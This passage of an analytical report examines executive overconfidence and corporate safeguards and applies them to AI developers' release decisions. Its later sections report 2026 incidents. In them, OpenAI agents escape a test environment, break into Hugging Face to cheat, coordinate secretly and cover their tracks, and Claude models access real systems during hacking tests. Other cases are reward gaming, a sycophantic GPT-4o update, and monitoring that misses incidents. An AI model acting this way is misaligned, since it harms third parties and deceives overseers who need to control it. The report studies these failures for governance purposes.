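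The evidence on acquisitions is mixed. Investors reacted no better to overconfident executives' deal announcements after the reforms than before. Over roughly eight months around a deal, these companies' shares lagged by 8.6 percentage points before the reforms and 3.8 points afterwards, but the improvement could be due to chance. Only the later figures for profit and market value show a clear change.

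### Companies that already complied

The reforms applied to nearly all listed companies, so the comparison has no control group of exempt companies. Banerjee and colleagues therefore separately examined companies that had already met the new standards for boards or audit committees in every year from 1998 to 2001. If new directors restrained the executives, little should have changed at these companies. The researchers conclude that the changes did not occur there.

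The figures in the working version support this conclusion only weakly. In comparisons of each company with itself over time, the investment gap shrank by 0.35% of assets in the whole sample and by 0.14% at companies that already had mostly independent boards. The smaller figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but this group supplied less than a quarter of the data, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.84% to a rise of 0.56%. The true effect at these companies could easily have been as large as in the whole sample.

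For some outcomes, the estimates for companies that already had mostly independent boards are close to the overall estimates. Market value relative to the industry average improved by 0.066 at these companies and by 0.070 overall, and company-specific risk fell by about the same amount in both. The working version also has no direct test of whether companies that complied early differed from the others.

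In a separate, more reassuring check, the least confident quarter of executives showed no similar fall in investment or risk after 2002, so the change was not common to all executives.

### Other explanations

Several reforms arrived together, so it is hard to attribute the result to independent directors. An executive who has to sign the accounts may become more careful whoever sits on her board. Comparison with the companies that already complied helps with this problem, because they too had to meet the new rules on certification and internal controls. But it can't show whether new directors improved the quality of advice or changed something else, such as pay. Paligorova found in *The Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on CEO Pay for Luck* that companies with weak boards tied pay more closely to performance after the reforms and rewarded luck less. Better incentives could have restrained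 overconfident executives at these companies even if their new directors never challenged a plan.

The reforms also followed the dot-com crash, which probably hit bold executives hardest. The crash changed who counted as overconfident. To be in the top quarter, an executive's options had to be about 139% in the money in 2000, but only 58% in 2002. The earlier group probably included many leaders of fast-growing technology companies, who would have been investing heavily anyway. Banerjee and colleagues report similar results when they leave out technology companies, leave out 2000 and 2001, or classify executives by their options in any year. These checks make the crash a less likely explanation but can't exclude it, since 2002 was also a bad year for companies that had expanded during the boom.

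The study counts 2002 as the first year after the reforms, although the stock exchanges did not require most of a company's directors to be independent until 2004. Some companies may have appointed new directors early, but if most waited, independent boards can't explain a change that began in 2002.

Some of the improvement in profit may also have come from accounting. Wisconsin School of Business' *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (2015) describes a study by Hsieh, Bedard and Johnstone, covering 1991 to 2009, which found that companies with overconfident chief executives continued to manage their earnings after the reforms. These companies were more likely than others to raise reported profit through accruals, the accounting entries that record income and costs before or after cash changes hands. They also spent unusually little on discretionary items, which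 raises profit now but may hurt the company later. Before the reforms, they were also more likely than others to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

According to Hsieh and colleagues, such methods explain at least some of the better operating performance that Banerjee and colleagues found. Accruals can't explain the fall in spending on buildings and equipment, so the evidence that the executives invested less is stronger than the evidence that they invested better. An AI developer that had to report safety measures to its board could likewise improve the reported figures more than the safeguards.

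### Strong boards and acquisitions

Kolasinski and Li (2011, final version 2013), in *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?*, studied boards more directly and used a different measure of overconfidence. They counted a chief executive as overconfident in a given year if, within the next two years, she bought her own company's shares and they then did worse on average than those of similar-sized companies over 180 days. Fewer than 7% of the yearly records met this test, far fewer than with most option measures. Because buying shares takes a deliberate decision, the test doesn't count executives as overconfident for procrastinating, though it can include some who were just unlucky.

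In the study, a strong board had between four and 12 members, most of them independent. An overconfident chief executive had 1.5 times the usual odds of making an acquisition in a given year without a strong board, and 1.11 times with one. For acquisitions in other industries, which more often lose money, the figures were 2.24 and 1.49. The difference between having and not having a strong board was statistically significant for acquisitions in other industries, but narrowly missed the usual threshold for acquisitions overall.

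Strong boards had no detectable effect on executives whose share purchases made money. This suggests that directors could distinguish justified confidence from overconfidence, or at least that they didn't obstruct every bold executive. Board independence alone had no clear effect. A large board of independent directors may be too unwieldy to stop a determined chief executive.

Strong boards seem to have prevented deals without improving the ones that went ahead. Investors reacted just as badly to an overconfident executive's acquisitions when the company had a strong board as when it did not. A board that works this way at an AI developer might block some dangerous releases without making the others safer.

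Companies chose these boards themselves, so the result is weaker evidence than a natural experiment would provide. Companies that choose strong boards may also differ in other ways that restrain a chief executive. Kolasinski and Li controlled for the company's age, complexity and past profits and the chief executive's power, one factor at a time, and the effect barely changed. They argue that a hidden cause would have to weaken the link between overconfidence and acquisitions specifically, and they can't think of one. But a cautious company culture might do that, since it could both favour independent directors and restrain an overconfident chief executive.

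A sceptical board might also get better information. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Skeptical Board Can Protect Shareholders From an Empire-Building CEO* describes a model by Gregor and Michaeli in which directors depend on the chief executive for facts about novel projects. If they lean slightly against approval, she has to provide more precise evidence to persuade them. Experienced directors have a similar effect because they could investigate for themselves. Leaning against approval is harmful for routine projects, where directors already know enough and would reject some good ones. But Gregor and Michaeli offer no data, and the chief executive in their model deliberately shapes the evidence to win approval, whereas an overconfident one might sincerely believe her evidence is complete.

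### Losing one's own money

Kolasinski and Li also looked at what chief executives did after losing money on their own shares. In their largest sample, which covers most listed American companies from 1988 to 2006, overconfident executives before their losses had about 2.1 times the usual odds of buying a company in another industry. Afterwards they were less likely than the average executive to do so. Investors reacted worse to the deals these executives made before their losses than to other companies' deals, by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points depending on the sample. After the losses, investors reacted about the same to both.

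This is a much stronger response than the finance chiefs showed when their market forecasts failed. An executive who buys her company's shares at a bad time loses her own money and can see how much, whereas a finance chief loses nothing when the actual return falls outside his forecast range. Executives who had made money on their purchases did not become more cautious, so the change probably doesn't come just from owning more shares.

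A fall in the company's share price might make acquisitions harder to pay for. The researchers reduced this problem by allowing for recent share returns and cash holdings. They also had to use later trades to identify which executives had been overconfident earlier, and some of these executives may just have been unlucky. A loss could make an unlucky executive more cautious too, even if her original judgement had been sound.

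AI executives can also lose money on their own shares, but they would learn nothing about their safeguards from a loss caused by weak sales. A near miss that costs the company nothing would affect them even less. To reproduce the effect, a developer would have to make executives lose their own money soon after a safeguard fails.

### Lawsuits by shareholders

American shareholders can sue a company together in a securities class action if its false statements cost them money. They must show that executives misled them on purpose or recklessly. An executive who sincerely expects good results may make careless promises, or keep quiet about a problem because she is sure she can fix it.

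Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues studied 1,375 lawsuits from 1996 to 2012 in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* (2018). Each year, shareholders sued about 4.5% of companies whose chief executive was not overconfident by the Holder 67 rule. The risk was about 1.5 percentage points, or about a third, higher at companies with an overconfident chief executive. Lawsuits against these companies succeeded about as often as the others, so the higher risk was not simply due to lawyers bringing weak cases.

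The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms again provide a natural experiment, and the evidence is better here. At companies that had not already met the main board requirements, an overconfident chief executive added 2.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of a lawsuit before the reforms and only 0.3 points afterwards. At companies that had met them, the reforms made little difference. The researchers tested the difference between the two groups directly and found it statistically significant. The working version of the investment study did not include such a test.

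They also found that executives changed after the first lawsuit. Overconfidence predicted a company's first lawsuit but not its second. Chief executives also held less valuable unexercised options after a first lawsuit, a sign that they had become less confident. Chief executives had always faced the threat of a lawsuit, so they seem to have learned something from being sued that they had not learned from the threat. This is consistent with Malmendier and Tate's model, which gives reason to doubt that liability can deter an executive who is certain nothing will go wrong.

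Both findings warrant caution. Fewer than 200 of the observations involve repeat lawsuits, so a real effect in that group could easily go unnoticed. A lawsuit usually follows a fall in the share price, which makes options less valuable whatever the executive believes, though the researchers tried to allow for this. An executive could also avoid a second lawsuit by saying less in public while staying just as confident. At an AI developer, such an executive might make vaguer statements about safety without making safer decisions.

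Companies also seemed less likely to hire overconfident chief executives after a lawsuit. About 67% of all chief executives in the sample counted as overconfident, compared with around 30% of those hired after a class action. This comparison exaggerates the change, because executives meet the Holder 67 rule only after holding very profitable options in at least two years, and new ones have had little time to do so. In their main test, the researchers made a fairer comparison, between new chief executives, and still found fewer overconfident ones at companies that shareholders had sued.

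### Risk officers and mine-safety records

Two other studies tested safeguards that an AI developer could copy. Neither measured overconfidence, so they can show whether a safeguard was associated with less risk, but not whether it worked by correcting an executive's judgement.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether a bank had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better share returns and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits in the next.

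In an earlier version, published in 2010 and based on the 74 largest listed banks, Ellul and Yerramilli found a pattern that may help explain how this worked. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. They had avoided a particular danger while it was still profitable, as a safety officer at an AI developer would have to do.

But no law forced these banks to appoint strong risk officers, and a cautious chief executive may both give her risk officer more power and take fewer risks herself. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. This removes any lasting difference in culture between banks, but not the effect of a new, more cautious chief executive who strengthens risk management and cuts lending in the same year. The study therefore can't show that a risk officer would restrain an overconfident leader who didn't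 want one.

The evidence on mine safety is closer to a natural experiment. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress made listed companies include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The mine-safety regulator already published these records online, so the law revealed almost nothing new. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to report with mines whose owners didn't. At the mines covered by the law, safety citations fell by 11%, injuries by 13% and output per worker by about 0.9%.

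Underreporting could explain some of the fall in injuries, because mines report their own. It explains the fall in citations less well, because government inspectors issue those. The drop in productivity also suggests that companies gave up some output to make their mines safer. Investors probably paid more attention to safety records once companies published them alongside their accounts, and executives may have too. Including counts of minor incidents in an AI developer's financial reports might have a similar effect.

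### Harm to people outside the company

The mine study measured injuries, but most of the other studies measured investment, profits or losses to shareholders. A board that stops a chief executive from wasting shareholders' money does not necessarily make the company safer. It could even cancel useful spending on equipment, which may be why overconfident executives' advantage in avoiding accidents shrank after Sarbanes-Oxley.

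Suppose releasing an AI model would earn its developer $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The company could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. Its shareholders would expect to gain $1 billion and lose $0.5 billion, while outsiders would expect to lose $4.5 billion. An overconfident chief executive who put the chance of harm at 0.1% would release the model. A perfectly calibrated board would correct her estimate to 1% but, if it acted only for shareholders, would still approve the release. Such a board would refuse only if the chance of harm were above 2%, while a board that counted all the harm would refuse at anything above 0.2%.

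## Release and scaling decisions at AI developers

A board can correct a chief executive's estimate of danger only if it knows the estimate. AI developers rarely publish such estimates, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described several of their own misjudgements in detail. These accounts are the most direct evidence of how AI developers weigh danger, but the companies wrote most of them afterwards, and none gives the odds an executive had in mind beforehand.

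### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million.

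OpenAI had expected the update to be a fairly subtle change. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some expert testers, who spend time with each new model before release, said that it "felt" slightly off and complained mostly about tone and style. None of them explicitly warned of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI did not require updates to pass a test for sycophancy.

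OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but released it because the trial users had reacted well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

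The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, and it judged the trial by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to get high ratings will probably get them in a trial too, whether or not its answers are good for people.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and expert testers complain about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. If users in a trial like 80% of the good updates but only 20% of the faulty ones, an update that drew a complaint and then did well in the trial has an 8% chance of being faulty. If users instead like 90% of the faulty updates because they are sycophantic, the chance is 27%. An executive who misunderstood the trial could therefore have weighed the testers' complaint correctly and still released the model.

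Willison (2025), writing on his own site, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule its testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials. The criticism is fair, but ordinary error explains this case better than overconfidence. The testers had not identified the fault, and OpenAI reversed the decision within days of seeing how the model behaved. The company was too sure of what it could learn from the trial, which is a mild form of overprecision. Money may have played a part, since people use a chatbot more if they like it, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that it was hurrying to beat a rival.

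OpenAI promised to start testing for sycophancy before each release. It also said it would block a launch over faults such as deception or an unreliable personality, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a fault was testers' impressions. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

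In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they also broke into a second company.

METR's investigation found that about 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, although only one or two had seemed responsible at first, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

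OpenAI had evidently believed that the test environment would contain the agents. It had left some safeguards "intentionally not enabled", which is normal in such tests because developers want to know what a model can do without them. The company therefore depended more on isolation and monitoring. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, and the monitoring failed to flag their activity.

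OpenAI knew that the risk of agents operating outside human control inside AI companies was worth studying. From February to March 2026, it joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a pilot study of that risk, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The agents had also been passing notes to one another for months before the attack, which was a more specific warning sign. But Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI said the agents had tried to cover their tracks, which would have made the notes harder to find.

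Hindsight probably makes the attack look more predictable than it was. One of the outside investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and described what had surprised her. If someone who studies these risks professionally was surprised, OpenAI's executives could have missed them without being unusually overconfident.

Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. OpenAI also let researchers from METR and Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. The researchers published their findings on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own technical report. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the company had still not disclosed everything. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. Later that month, it disclosed that agents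 had escaped again, and it paused training for the second time in three months.

No single explanation accounts for all of this. Failing to foresee an unknown flaw is an ordinary error, but running the test with so little protection against a failure of the isolation is better evidence of overestimation. People who build secure systems normally assume that any one barrier can fail. Revenue is a poor explanation for the test itself, which earned nothing. Competition could have left too little time to build better monitoring, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

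The second escape is harder to excuse than the first because OpenAI by then knew what its agents could do. It may have overrated its repairs, or it may have known they were incomplete, since Axios had reported on 1 September in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that developers could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay contained during tests. An executive who accepts this and continues testing is knowingly taking a risk.

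### Anthropic's tests that were not offline

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests two days later. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had believed that they had no connection, and the models' written instructions contained the same claim.

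In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, but its result is not conclusive because it relied on AI review. Alan Chan of GovAI has called the AI tools that investigators used on the OpenAI agents' records "super, super unreliable".

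The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that one incident in April had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The office added that Anthropic had given no reason to think its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports that complaint. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents took place in six test runs, among about 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of 1% would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a sample of 10% a 47% chance, so finding nothing in such a sample was almost no evidence that nothing had happened.

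Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. If each environment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being left online by mistake, an engineer who is 99.9% sure that any given test is offline is perfectly calibrated. But across 2,000 such environments, there is an 86% chance that at least one is online, so anyone who is 99.9% sure that all of them are offline is badly overconfident.

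In April the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused work on most new features, but it overlooked tests, especially those that partners ran. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, which The Next Web reported, was a similar mistake. In both cases, people could have discovered the gap by checking whether the protection was working.

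Anthropic had also described milder versions of the models' behaviour, in which some models explained away inconvenient evidence and others acted recklessly to finish a task. But its pre-release checks did not reveal how severe the problem was. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real. It later built such an exercise, and Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

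In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation, and it based this largely on the models' written reasoning. Later it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic then concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims". The July explanation is a clear example of overprecision. Anthropic blamed its wish to publish quickly and corrected itself within about six weeks.

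The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident while testing the same model, Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access, as they usually did. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own four incidents, whereas AISI's testers knew the model had internet access but misjudged what it would do with it. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default.

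Like Anthropic, AISI trusted a model too much during a hacking test, even though it is a government institute with no product to sell and no rival to beat. This makes it less likely that greed or a founder's unusual self-belief caused the failures at Anthropic. The whole field seems to have underestimated how far these models would go to finish a task.

The configuration error was therefore ordinary, but Anthropic did not verify its protection and overestimated it. Competition may also have contributed. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new training environments, the simulated tasks its models learn from, faster than it could check them. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws helped cause the models' behaviour. Under less competitive pressure, it might have waited until its checks caught up.

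Anthropic paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Before resuming, it added a monitor that blocks an agent's escape attempts before they take effect. It required partners to verify that each test was isolated before starting it, and asked them to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

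### METR's review of a low risk estimate

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a different kind of case because no disaster has contradicted it. The company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from very low in February to low. It also disclosed a model it was using internally and did not plan to release.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect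 a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Two people can agree on how risky today's model is for different reasons and then disagree widely about the next one. Suppose the risk is the chance that a model has dangerous aims, times the chance that the safeguards fail, times the chance that the model can cause a catastrophe. The figures below are invented.

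| | An executive who trusts her safeguards | A reviewer who doubts them |
|---|---|---|
| Model has dangerous aims | 1% | 10% |
| Safeguards fail | 10% | 50% |
| Model is capable enough | 50% | 1% |
| Risk today | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk once a model is certainly capable enough | 0.1% | 5% |

The executive and the reviewer agree exactly about the current model, but their estimates for the more capable model differ by a factor of 50. An executive who takes the reviewer's agreement as support for her safeguards could go ahead with a model that the reviewer considers far too dangerous.

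Anthropic called it "very unlikely" that its models had a severe, hidden misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. That conclusion also depends on how well four weaker claims combine. Anthropic claimed that pre-release tests and experience with earlier models each made such misalignment "unlikely", and that two arguments about training each made it "somewhat unlikely".

Suppose that, starting from even odds, two arguments would each reduce the chance to 15% ("unlikely") and two others would each reduce it to 30% ("somewhat unlikely"). If the four arguments were independent, together they would reduce it to about 0.6%. But they might all fail for the same reason, for instance if models behave well whenever they recognise a test. In the worst case, the four together would be no stronger than the best one, leaving the chance at 15%. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise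 tests more often than it thinks.

METR had also objected to an earlier rating. In May 2026, it concluded that the February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low (METR, 2026).

Jurkovic and colleagues called METR's October review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR received much more access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very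 unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

Overprecision fits this case best of the possible explanations. Anthropic's estimate may well have been right, but the company expressed more certainty than its evidence could support. However, it raised its rating between February and August, whereas the most overprecise finance chiefs hardly changed their ranges. Incentives could also explain some of the certainty, because a company that rates its own risk as high would find it hard to justify continuing. The report alone can't show which explanation is right, because an executive who privately thought the risk was higher could have approved the same wording.

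### Leaders who warn of catastrophe

The heads of AI developers generally talk as though they take its dangers seriously. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and the Future of Life Institute has collected many of their other warnings. Other industry leaders have been more relaxed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence.

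Altman's tone has changed more than once. In 2023 he said that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", but in 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "manageable". Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* reports that in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, he acknowledged that AI could escape human control and argued for pacing its development. A well-calibrated person would also become more worried after such an incident. But Altman may have been adapting to his audience each time, and he gave no probabilities that could show which explanation is right.

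In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He admitted that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' written reasoning, which it had mainly counted on to check their alignment. He promised that the company would unilaterally hold off on further scaling if necessary, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

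His essay is some of the best evidence against overplacement, because "no laboratory" includes his own. But his statement is hard to test, because he gives no date for "much longer" and a company could slow down slightly and say that it was no longer scaling at maximum speed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay appeared, and two days after the essay it revealed that it had an even more powerful model.

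Developers have also held back some of their work, which costs more than a warning.

| Date | What the company held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model | Its staff noticed the model gaming its rewards |
| April 2026 | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Faulty environments were appearing faster than staff could fix them |
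| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Anthropic paused some training for several weeks | Its own incidents and AISI's |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training again | Another escape |
| About 1 December 2026 | Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models | Safety measures had fallen behind |

The three pauses in August and September followed public incidents, so they show that the companies reacted to bad news but not that the companies had expected it. Anthropic's decisions in February and April are better evidence of good judgement, because the company acted on its own monitoring before any outsider complained. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

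Employees have been blunter than their leaders. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve the problem. His estimate is consistent with the company's "low" rating, which covered only the models it had by mid-July 2026, but it means that he expects the risk to grow a great deal.

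On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at two developers doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Anthropic's release pause came about a week later. The timing doesn't prove that the staff changed anyone's mind, but nothing in these reports resembles what happened at OceanGate, where Stockton Rush fired the employee who warned him and kept diving.

Some critics think AI leaders' warnings about the technology are mainly for show. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. In 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A leader can sincerely fear AI and still oppose a particular law, but a leader who trusts his own company's judgement more than anyone else's would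 be likely to oppose outside checks.

### Why they continue anyway

A leader who says that AI could kill everyone can keep building it without contradicting herself. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if her company continues and 12% if it stops, because a less careful rival would take its place. Continuing then seems to make the world safer. Public warnings usually concern the first estimate, but the decision also depends on the second, which leaders seldom state.

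Overplacement could easily distort the second number, the risk without the company. If the company is no more careful than the rival that would replace it, that risk might also be 10%. If the remaining developers felt able to slow down with one fewer competitor, it might fall to 9%. The leader would then be making the world more dangerous, even though her estimate of the risk of continuing was correct.

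If the leaders of five developers each believe that their own company is the safest, at least four of them are wrong. But a leader could also justify continuing development by believing that their company is safer than the least careful of the five, and four of them could be right about that.

Pachocki thinks the strongest reason for continuing is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems. He also thinks alignment research has usually advanced together with AI in general, so stopping one might stop the other. These reasons don't depend on OpenAI being the safest developer, but they do require it to keep its own models under control. He warned that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

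Competition explains much of what overconfidence does not. Amodei wants developers to slow down so that safety work can catch up, but the limits he proposes depend on the whole industry coordinating. Anthropic has also called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate a slowdown as soon as possible. An executive who feared that a slower company would lose its influence would ask for limits on the whole industry, while one who simply believed that her own safeguards were good enough would have less reason to ask for limits that also bind her company. The American government has been reluctant to help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not.

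The warnings are therefore good evidence that these leaders take the general danger seriously, but not that they judge their own safeguards well, since someone can rightly worry about AI as a whole and still assume that a particular filter is on. Anthropic's leaders, for example, had been warning about AI for years when the company failed to notice that its tests were online.

The incidents of 2026 also give OpenAI and Anthropic little reason to consider themselves much safer than each other. Anthropic can point out that its models acted alone and did not try to hide their actions, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together. But Anthropic discovered its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one first.

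## Safeguards now in place at AI developers

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let more outsiders examine their models, but hardly any of those outsiders can stop a release. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board has the clearest power to do so.

### Boards

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's operating company and appoints its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI confirmed this in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which it signed so that the state would not oppose its restructuring. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed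 the committee's existing authority.

Under the memorandum, directors who make safety decisions must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a release that might cause $500 billion in harm, an ordinary board loyal to shareholders would accept up to a 2% chance of that harm, but OpenAI's directors should in principle reject the release if the chance is above 0.2%.

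Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for the delays, so it is hard to judge how sceptical the committee is.

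The committee's main weakness is that it depends on the company for information. Company leaders brief it on the safety tests of major models, as OpenAI explained when it made the committee independent. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee, which might have disagreed.

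The nonprofit's board also largely overlaps with the company's. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who didn't sit on both. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked for the US government, has joined the nonprofit board and the committee, and will only observe the company's board. Two other recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

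OpenAI's committee most resembles the strong boards that Kolasinski and Li studied, which seemed to prevent some bad acquisitions without improving the rest. It would be a better check if it had technical staff who could read incident reports before executives decided which ones to share with the committee. The nonprofit can also change the committee's authority, though it must notify the Attorney General before any material change.

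Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees can therefore help replace a board that tolerates a reckless chief executive, though only slowly. They vote on a model's release only if the case for releasing it relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models.

Anthropic's original arrangement also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If that provision remains in place after the company's share offering, shareholders, who profit from releases, could weaken a body meant to be independent of them.

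### Written thresholds

A safety framework can restrain an overconfident executive because the company writes the rules before it knows which model they will delay. The British government likewise sets in advance the uplifts it adds to the cost estimates of large projects. But an AI developer can rewrite its framework when the rules become inconvenient, while a British planner can't lower the official uplift.

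*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal by copying one another.

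Stelling and colleagues graded AI developers only on their written safety commitments. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable", which an executive can interpret to suit the model under review. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, and several developers have since revised their frameworks.

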